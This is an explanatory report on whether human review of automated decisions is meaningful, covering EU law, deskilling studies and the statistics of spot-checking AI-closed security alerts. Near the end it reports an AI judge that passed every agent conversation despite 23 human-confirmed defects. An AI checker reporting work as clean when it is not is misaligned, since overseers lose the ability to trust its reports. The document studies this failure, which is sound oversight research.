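| Other information | Codes and policy, but no patient file | An interview built around the software's questions | The caller's account and the family's history |
| Formal authority | Doctor signs the denial | Clerk has the final say | Screener decides, with a supervisor for the highest scores |
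| Cost of disagreeing | Slower work, on a monthly scorecard | A justification | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores |

Reviewers in all three places could in principle reject the automated decision, so formal authority doesn't explain the contrast. Formal authority may also give reviewers little practical control. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says it is a mistake to assume that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system.

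How hard it is to disagree with the system probably matters, but Allegheny's screeners also faced obstacles to disagreeing, at least for the highest scores. The clearer difference is that they had evidence that did not come from the machine and enough time to use it. The Polish clerks had time to talk to people, but the software set the questions they asked and the answers they could record. An extra five minutes would have helped a Cigna doctor little without the patient's file.

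Three cases can't show how much each factor contributed, and the comparison is uneven because only the Allegheny researchers could measure how people responded to errors. Some Polish clerks may have been just as discerning, and the fewer than 4% of profiles they changed may have been the ones with the worst errors.

### Can a human-review requirement do harm?

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 of them. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, others emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. All assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't.

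His second objection, which follows from the first, is that promising human oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm easier to adopt even when people can't provide the promised protection. The promise gives the public a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the person who signs the decision. The Polish case fits this argument quite well. Officials could present the software as advice for clerks, although the important choices were in a formula that clerks could neither see nor change.

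An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports Green's first objection. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. One version of the AI discriminated, and another was programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair AI but were still affected by their own prejudices.

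In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override an AI. Discrimination is also hard to recognise in a single case. A recommendation to hire one man over one woman may look reasonable, and the bias becomes obvious only when somebody compares hundreds of recommendations. Allegheny's screeners could recognise a faulty score more easily, because it could conflict with the record of the family they were considering.

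Allegheny is the best reply to Green's first objection because it shows that some people can recognise some errors in real work. *How Context Matters* also counts against the objection, since if working conditions shape oversight, poor oversight in one office doesn't prove that people are incapable of it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises European law for saying too little about the quality of oversight and about the overseers' place in an organisation's governance. This criticism supports improving the oversight requirements rather than abandoning them.

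The Cigna lawsuit suggests that requiring a human decision can give customers grounds to sue, even if the requirement also protects the company from blame. The patients' claims for benefits failed, but they could still challenge the process because their plans promised a decision by a medical director. California law also requires a licensed professional to make such decisions. Without these requirements, Cigna could have argued that nobody had promised the patients a human decision.

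Green's proposal can accommodate much of this. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Allegheny's arrangement might pass such a test. The disagreement is then mostly about who has to prove what. It seems reasonable to expect the agency to provide the evidence, because reviewers behaved so differently in these cases and the agency controls the records and the working conditions.

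### How European law identifies nominal review

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under European guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation can't avoid this rule by "fabricating human involvement", for example by adding a person who approves everything, and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The consultation adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

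The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA disclosed only general information and argued that it supplied scores while its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could deny having made a decision, the lender could say that a person had made it, and the woman would have no protection against the score that had determined the outcome.

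This test depends on how much the machine's output influences the decision, not merely on whether a person makes the final decision, but it is still hard to apply. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, which is evidence of strong influence. But a careful reviewer working with a very accurate system would also agree with it almost every time. To tell the two situations apart, a court would need to know what else the reviewer looked at and what she did when the system was wrong.

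Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

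Awareness alone may not achieve much, since Skitka and colleagues' training for students had mixed results. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and does not explicitly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. A regulator could still argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively in 1.2 seconds per case.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

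Even then, Article 14 might not cover a system like Poland's. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only applies rules written entirely by people, and the Polish formula added up points that officials had chosen. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions, however, applies to simple scoring as well as to machine learning.

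## Do people lose the skills they need to check the machine?

A reviewer with enough time, independent evidence and real authority can still fail if she doesn't know how to judge the case. People usually call this deskilling, but an analyst who does badly without AI may have lost her skill through lack of practice, may never have learned it, or may still have it but try less hard because she is used to having help.

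| Problem | Sign in a test without AI | What would restore performance |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | An experienced analyst does worse than she used to | Renewed practice |
| Non-acquisition | A recruit does worse than earlier recruits did at the same stage | Teaching |
| Reduced effort | Anyone does worse than she could | A reason to try harder, or some time without AI |

Deskilling and reduced effort are easy to confuse because both lower an experienced person's score. But if a SOC's AI failed during an attack, analysts who had only been making less effort would probably recover quickly, while those who had forgotten how to read raw logs would not.

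Results from studies of doctors are mixed on whether AI weakens existing skills. Experiments with learners show more clearly that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill, although the effect seems to depend heavily on how they use it.

### Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so hospitals use them to judge doctors' performance. AI software can analyse the video during the examination and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

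*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the software on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell six points, from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for the margin of error, the drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

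The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill practised for so long, especially since the doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. This describes reduced effort better than deskilling, the word used in the paper's title.

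The drop may also have had nothing to do with AI. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795, so the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their searching. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal of the study, Zhou (2025) considers this an important gap and thinks the patients in the two periods probably differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The drop did persist after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

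Chance could also account for some of the drop. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had one of the largest falls, about 12 points. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, whether or not it introduces AI.

If the effect is real, comparing doctors' results with and without AI could exaggerate its benefit. After AI was introduced in the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, both below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit in the same way, by comparing AI with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered. Zhou replies that one would first have to check whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

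van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, argue that losing some unaided skill need not be harmful. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to the rest, such as making sure the camera has seen every fold of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it will need when the AI is absent or misleading. A person who reviews closed alerts is there precisely for the occasions when the AI is misleading, so she belongs to the exception. In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as designed to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

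### Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both papers, so they do not come from rival groups.

| | Poland | Norway |
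|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided examinations | 795 before AI, 648 after | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the later examinations | On days without AI, while doctors still used it on other days | After the clinics had removed the AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one growth of 5 mm or more |
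| Detection rate | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. Among the experienced doctors, three did worse after using AI and three did better.

The difference in timing could reconcile the two studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI reduces doctors' unaided performance while they still use it on other days, and that the loss disappears once they no longer have it. We would expect this if the Polish doctors had relaxed without forgetting anything. However, nobody has followed a group of doctors through both the decline and the recovery, so this explanation is still a guess.

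Experiments outside medicine make it plausible that effort can fall quickly after people use AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI, but afterwards they did worse unaided than people who had never had it, and were more likely to give up. They probably made less effort rather than lost the ability to read during an experiment. Liu attributes the decline to AI leading people to expect immediate answers.

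The two colonoscopy studies also measured different things. In the Polish study, an adenoma of any size counted if a laboratory confirmed it, while in the Norwegian study a growth counted only if the doctor judged it by eye to be at least 5 mm. If doctors used to AI overlook mainly tiny growths, the Norwegian study would not have detected the problem. The Polish results are compatible with this possibility, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before AI and 0.063 after). But advanced adenomas were rare enough that the Polish study could have missed a moderate decline.

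The change among experienced doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study was not statistically significant. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a loss of a few points would fit the data. The researchers calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, and the experienced doctors did more than 1,000 in each phase. The margin of error puts these doctors' final detection rate at roughly 23% to 31%, compared with 28.3% at the start.

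Even so, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have been a poor test of dependence on AI. Their detection rate was 26.7% while they used it, slightly lower than before, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some were reluctant to use it. If so, those doctors were unlikely to become dependent on it.

The inexperienced doctors did benefit while they had AI, when their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. Their final rate of 36.3% is weak evidence that they learned something from it, because most of the apparent gain over their starting rate comes from a change in who did the examinations. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had performed just as they did at the beginning, this change alone would have raised the group's rate to 35.8%. The group also did too few examinations in the last phase,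 476, to rule out a moderate loss. The average examination in the last phase took place about 17 months after the average one in the first, so ordinary learning on the job could also have hidden some harm from AI.

### A third study, from Japan

Timing can't fully explain the disagreement. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors, like those in Poland, worked both with and without it. Over three years, their detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre installed AI kept improving, while the others showed no significant change.

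This analysis covered 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). It is larger and longer than the Polish study, but over three years the doctors could also have improved for other reasons. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, welcomes the results as reassuring but notes that they come from one centre, that the study left out beginners, and that some of the researchers had developed the AI.

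*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double that in the rooms with it. The letter suggests that the AI distracted doctors by directing their attention to trivial growths. That would be a problem of attention, not skill, since it arose while the AI was on. But the researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics and did not assign them to rooms at random, and a large cancer is hard to overlook, so sicker patients may have gone to the rooms without AI.

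These studies give little reason to think that AI has made experienced doctors forget how to find growths. The Polish result could plausibly be due to reduced effort, or to a busy winter with different patients.

AI triage could still be worse for skills than AI in colonoscopy. A doctor who uses AI still steers the camera through the whole bowel and watches the video, so she keeps practising the search. An analyst gets no practice from an alert that a machine closes before she opens it.

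### Which skills pilots lose

Airline pilots are a closer comparison in this respect, because a flight computer does all the navigating. The pilot enters the route before departure. The computer then tracks the aircraft's position, detects when it has reached each point on the route, and directs it to the next.

A 1971 experiment suggested that mental skills would suffer most from a lack of practice. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental work such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was abnormal.

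Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to automation. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic flight controls off, but the group's hand-flying was mostly intact, if slightly rusty.

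Navigation was much worse. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate without the computer, but none still practised it. Only one completed the simulated arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Almost all could still operate the old radio equipment. They made errors because they did not consistently check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted altitude.

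The researchers also disabled the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments, then introduced three faults. The table gives the number of pilots, out of 16, who responded in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter responding late | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 |

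Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but many still handled it poorly. When one altimeter was faulty, 12 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although another altimeter in the cockpit was working. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had kept up their navigation. So they can't show that the pilots had got worse, although the 1971 experiment makes this likely. They also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about, and pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow closely what the automation is doing. But an easily distracted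 pilot might navigate badly even if she had never flown with a computer.

Hand-flying skills may decline more than these results suggest. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has reduced pilots' manual skills too.

Most of an analyst's work uses skills like those the pilots had trouble with. To investigate an alert, she has to keep track of what has happened so far, know which log to open next, and recognise when two records disagree. If the comparison holds, an analyst who has relied on AI for years may still sense that its summary is odd but fail to work out what is wrong. A SOC that tested only whether its analysts could recognise suspicious alerts might miss this.

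### Learning with an AI that does the work

The pilots had already learned to navigate, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when people have AI while they are first learning a skill. They asked 52 professional programmers to complete a task with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned.

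The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the experiment. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work, which is the part of programming closest to checking a machine's output. The programmers with AI learned less and finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

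Not everyone who used AI learned less. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways people used the assistant from screen recordings. In the three that preserved learning, the programmer kept thinking about the problem, for example by asking for explanations. People who handed over the whole task saved some time but learned little about the library. However, the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

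Other experiments point in the same direction, but their overall effects differ. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took supervised tests. Without the AI assistant, those who had studied with it did better than those who had not. The gain was moderate, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of it remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to write text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. Similarly, the harm in Liu's trials was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In a third experiment, with 117 people, Fan and colleagues found that those who had help from ChatGPT wrote better essays than those who did not, but detected no difference in how much the two groups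 learned.

AI can help people learn or prevent them from learning, and the difference seems to be whether they still do the thinking. A recruit working with AI triage has little choice about this, because the machine closes most of the alerts before she sees them, and she can't ask for an explanation of a case she doesn't know about. She may still learn a good deal from the escalated cases, particularly if she investigates them before reading the machine's reasoning, but they show her little of what harmless traffic looks like.

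The experiments cover much shorter periods than the years people spend in a job. A programmer who did badly on the quiz might still have learned the library well over the following month, once she had to fix her own mistakes. A recruit in a SOC may have fewer chances to learn this way, because she may never hear about an attack that she and the machine both missed.

### What security workers say about their own skills

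Swimlane, a company that sells security automation, surveyed 500 security workers and managers in the United States and Britain in August and September 2026. All worked for organisations that already used AI. Kitson (2026), in *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*, reports that 62% said AI was helping them develop their skills and 24% said it was limiting them.

These are opinions collected by a vendor, and people are often poor judges of what they have learned. Job satisfaction is no better a guide to learning. Zorz (2026), in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*, reports that AI had made work more satisfying for 91% of those who said it held back their skills and 92% of those who said it helped develop them. An analyst may be happy because she is learning to handle difficult investigations or because the work has become easier.

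*AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) also reports that 92% of respondents believed they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but the survey didn't test whether they could. In Moosmann and colleagues' test, SOC employees seldom gave a correct justification even when their verdict was right, which is a reason to be cautious about such confidence.

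The answers about recruits are more worrying. About 47% of respondents expected AI to make the profession harder to enter, 37% because employers would demand more of beginners and 10% because junior analysts would have fewer chances to gain experience. Zorz writes that if AI takes over the repetitive cases that used to teach beginners the job while employers ask for more experience, somebody will have to train beginners deliberately.

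### Measuring analysts' skill over time

None of the SOC studies described earlier tested how well the same analysts worked without AI before and after months of using it. The 14-month university SOC study compared analysts' reports with the assistant's drafts, and the 58 people in Tariq and colleagues' two experiments judged too few cases to reveal any lasting gain or loss in skill. A large employer or vendor may have run such tests privately. Without published tests, the argument that AI triage deskills analysts relies mainly on the comparison with pilots.

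A study of whether analysts lose these skills would begin before the AI was introduced. Researchers would give analysts recorded alerts from past incidents, some harmless and some real attacks, and ask them to investigate from the raw logs. The researchers would score how many attacks the analysts caught, how many false alarms they raised, and whether they could reconstruct what the attacker had done. They would test reconstruction because the pilots often noticed a fault but couldn't deal with it.

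The SOCs would then adopt AI triage at different times, in random order, and every analyst would take a new version of the test every few months. Analysts still waiting for the AI would form a comparison group, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. Their scores would show how much results changed for other reasons, such as experience or a busy period.

The researchers could also distinguish lost skill from reduced effort by slipping similar alerts, without an AI verdict, into the analysts' ordinary work. People usually try hard on a test they know about, so if AI users did worse only on the hidden alerts, they would still have the skill but be using it less. If they did worse on both the known test and the hidden alerts, deskilling would be the more likely explanation.

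Recruits would need a separate comparison. The researchers could randomly assign some to sort alerts by hand for their first six months and others to start with AI triage, then test both groups after the same time on the job. Some recruits who started with AI might learn more, since they would spend more time on real attacks.

The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose analysts without AI catch 80% of the attacks in the test and analysts who have used AI triage catch 70%. If each analyst judges 20 attacks, and a tenth of the variation in results comes from some analysts being consistently better than others, researchers would need about 43 analysts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Together, the two groups would equal the entire staff of about nine SOCs of typical size. The study would need even more analysts if everyone in a SOC had to start using AI on the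 same day, and somewhat fewer if everyone were also tested at the start of the study.

At the end, some of the experienced analysts would work without AI for a month and then retake the test. A quick recovery would support Pedersen and colleagues' suggestion that the loss is temporary. If scores rose only gradually with practice, the SOC would know not to count on the analysts' old skills in the first days after its AI failed.

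## What can a spot check of machine-closed cases reveal?

Even an analyst who has kept all her skills can recognise a missed attack only if she opens the alert. If the SOC in the running example spot-checks 2% of the 9,000 alerts the machine closes each week, she will read 180, and all five missed attacks will usually be among the other 8,820. A sample this small also gives only a rough estimate of how many attacks the machine misses.

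Analysts already investigate the 1,000 escalated cases, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that those cases alone can't be used to put a limit on how many attacks the machine might have closed. Two weeks could have identical escalated cases even if every closed alert was harmless in one week and a real attack in the other. Someone who looked only at the escalated cases couldn't tell the two weeks apart. Lawyers face the same problem when software searches a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. They read a sample of the documents the software left out, which they call elusion sampling.

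### The chance of catching a missed attack

Each of the five missed attacks has a 2% chance of being in the sample. The chance that all five are left out is about 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so a reviewer who recognises every attack she sees has a 9.6% chance of finding at least one. If she recognises only half, each attack has a 1% chance of being found, and her chance of finding any falls to 4.9%.

Half is not an especially pessimistic assumption. The British mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' study found only 39% of the cancers their software missed, and those cancers made up a much larger share of the cases than attacks do here.

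At ten minutes per alert, 180 checks take 30 hours and turn up an average of 0.1 attacks. Finding one attack therefore takes about 300 hours, or 600 if the reviewer recognises only half of them. Among the escalated cases, where one in 22 is real, it takes less than four hours. A manager who only wanted to catch more attacks would almost certainly do better to spend the 30 hours there, if some escalated cases were still waiting for review.

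Larger samples help, but they soon use up the labour that AI triage was supposed to save. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for a reviewer who recognises every attack, and the second is for one who recognises half. The last column shows how many missed attacks there could still be if the reviewer finds none in a week, using a rule explained below.

| Alerts checked per week | Full-time analysts needed | Chance of finding at least one of 5 | Missed attacks still possible after a clean week |
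|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.75 | 9.6% / 4.9% | 150 / 300 |
| 385 | 1.6 | 20% / 10% | 70 / 140 |
| 900 | 3.75 | 41% / 23% | 30 / 60 |
| 2,400 | 10 | 79% / 51% | 10 / 20 |

The spot check in the last row would occupy the entire staff of a typical SOC. Even then, a reviewer who recognises half the attacks would find none in nearly half of all weeks.

### What a week without finds means

Most weeks, the reviewer will find nothing. Surgeons face a similar problem when they want to estimate the risk of an operation that has not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula, now known as the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/*n*, for *n* above 30.

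The rule follows from the chance of finding nothing. Suppose a share *t* of the closed alerts are real attacks. A perfect reviewer who checks *n* of them finds none with a probability of about (1 − *t*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *t* at which this probability is 5%, so

*n* × ln(1 − *t*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *t* is small, ln(1 − *t*) is close to −*t*, which gives *t* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 180 checks, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1.7%, or up to 150 missed attacks among 9,000 closed alerts. If the reviewer recognises only half of the attacks she sees, that limit doubles to 300. We know that the true number is five, but the SOC can't tell from its clean week whether the machine has missed five attacks or 150.

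A clean week is still evidence against 150 missed attacks, because only about one week in 20 would be clean at that rate, compared with nine in ten if the machine missed five. But less extreme failures would often go unnoticed. If the machine missed 50 attacks a week, ten times as many as it does, a perfect reviewer would still find nothing in more than a third of weeks.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also warn that missed items can be a small share of the whole pile but a large share of the items that matter. Here the machine escalated 45 real attacks. If it missed five others, its sensitivity is 90%, but if it missed 150, it is only 23%. A report that at least 98% of closures were correct would be true in both cases.

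The same misunderstanding seems common in legal work. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that people who sell or promote document-review software greatly exaggerate how precisely samples can measure the share of relevant documents found. It says samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure, "but cannot guarantee success".

### When the reviewer raises false alarms

So far we have assumed that the reviewer never mistakes a harmless alert for an attack. Suppose instead that she has a specificity of 99% and recognises half of the real attacks. Her 180 weekly checks will produce about 1.8 false alarms and 0.05 true finds, or 36 false alarms for each attack she finds, and somebody has to investigate them all.

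Epidemiologists have a way to correct for such errors, because they often estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. Let *t* again be the true share of attacks among the closed alerts, *a* the share that the reviewer flags, *Se* her sensitivity and *Sp* her specificity. She flags some real attacks and some harmless alerts, so

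*a* = *Se* × *t* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*t* = (*a* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

The formula is correct on average if *Se* and *Sp* are known, but with so few attacks it is nearly useless for a single week. The table shows the result the SOC would get for different numbers of flagged alerts.

| Alerts flagged out of 180 | Estimated missed attacks that week |
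|---|---|
| 1 | −82 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 122 |

One flag more or less changes the estimate by about 100 attacks, and a total of one flag makes it negative. Edwards and colleagues note that an impossible estimate can be a sign that the assumed sensitivity or specificity is wrong. In this example both are right, and the estimate is negative because the reviewer happened to raise fewer false alarms than usual.

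Small errors in the assumed specificity can also greatly distort the estimate. If the SOC assumed the reviewer's specificity was 99% when it was actually 98.9%, the estimate would be too high by about 18 attacks a week, more than three times the real number.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with a far higher base rate. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. After correction, the estimated share with HIV was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mostly because the test's specificity came from a validation study with only 32 uninfected women.

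A SOC can avoid the specificity problem by having a senior analyst investigate every flag before counting it. If the analyst judges them all correctly, *Sp* is effectively 100% and the formula simplifies to *t* = *a*/*Se*. But nobody rechecks the alerts that the reviewer passed, so the SOC still needs to know *Se*, the share of attacks the reviewer recognises.

### A lax reviewer makes the machine look better

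Laboratories that screen Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer have dealt with this problem for decades. American rules require them to recheck at least 10% of the smears first read as negative, and many have used the results to calculate how many abnormal smears the first reader missed.

In *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001) used a clinical trial of 25,124 slides to measure how often a second reading misses abnormal slides. At the lowest threshold for abnormality, routine manual rescreening found 11 cases and missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the rate for the first reading. Rescreening with AutoPap, an automated system, found 80 and missed 34%. Manual rescreening reduced the laboratory's overall miss rate by less than 1%, and Renshaw and colleagues concluded that laboratories cannot use it to calculate how often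 first readers err.

The second readers therefore closely resemble the hypothetical lax reviewer. They were trained people checking slides that somebody had already judged negative, as an analyst reviewing closed alerts does. Their poor results are consistent with the low-prevalence effect, though the slides were probably also harder, since one reader had already misjudged them.

The effect on the laboratories' figures was large. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009) write in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* that most laboratories that relied on rescreening reported sensitivities well above 95%, while the true figure in large blinded studies was consistently around 80%. Suppose a laboratory receives 100 abnormal smears and the first readers find 80. If second readers recheck every negative smear but recognise only 30% of the abnormal ones, they will find six of the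 remaining 20. The laboratory will then calculate a sensitivity of 80 out of 86, or 93%. It could divide six by 0.3 to get the 20 smears the first readers missed, but only if it knew that its second readers recognised just 30% of them.

The same thing could happen in a SOC whose reviewer becomes complacent. Suppose she recognised 80% of attacks when she began, and the SOC keeps dividing her confirmed finds by 0.8 to estimate how many attacks the machine misses. If she recognises only 20% a year later, the estimate will fall to an average of 1.25 a week, even though the machine still misses five. Her decline will look like an improvement in the machine, and the SOC might even decide to check less.

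The correction therefore needs a current measurement of the reviewer's sensitivity, which seeded cases can provide but ordinary spot checks can't. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of such information is perhaps the largest obstacle to using the estimator. They also stress that the measurement has to apply to the cases in question. A reviewer who catches 80% of obvious test attacks may catch far fewer of the attacks the machine missed.

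A reviewer who approves everything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero and no correction is possible. Results become erratic well before that point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can grow sharply as *Se* + *Sp* − 1 approaches zero.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real automated checker that flagged nothing. A company used a language model to judge conversations in which an AI agent took food and drink orders. The quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review of the same batch confirmed 23 distinct defects. The language model had often recorded similar problems in its notes, but the company's software did not connect its judgements to the gate. Because the gate flagged nothing, the estimator could only return zero or less,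 so somebody had to read the conversations to find out how bad the agent was.

### Checking where the machine was least sure

Most alerts in a random sample are ones that nobody would doubt. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes random sampling as inefficient when the cases of interest are extremely rare, and favours sampling more informative cases. If the machine attaches a confidence score to each verdict, the SOC can use stratified sampling, grouping the closed alerts by score and checking a larger share of some groups than of others.

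For example, the SOC could separate the 900 alerts that the machine closed with the least confidence from the other 8,100, then use 135 of its 180 checks on the first group and 45 on the second. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, it has to weight the ones it finds. Each attack found in the first group counts as 900/135, or about 6.7, and each one found in the second counts as 8,100/45, or 180. Without these weights, the SOC would greatly overestimate the machine's errors whenever they were concentrated in the low-confidence group.

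How well this works depends on where the five missed attacks are. The table assumes a reviewer who recognises every attack.

| Location of the missed attacks | Chance of finding at least one | Hours per attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with simple random sampling | 9.6% | 300 |
| 4 among the uncertain alerts, 1 among the rest | 48% | 50 |
| All 5 among the alerts the machine was sure about | 2.7% | 1,080 |

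The same 30 hours of checking will find many more missed attacks if the machine's errors tend to have low confidence scores, but if they have high scores, the SOC would have done better to choose alerts at random. The rule of three shows the same weakness, because even 45 clean checks in the second group are consistent with up to about 540 missed attacks there.

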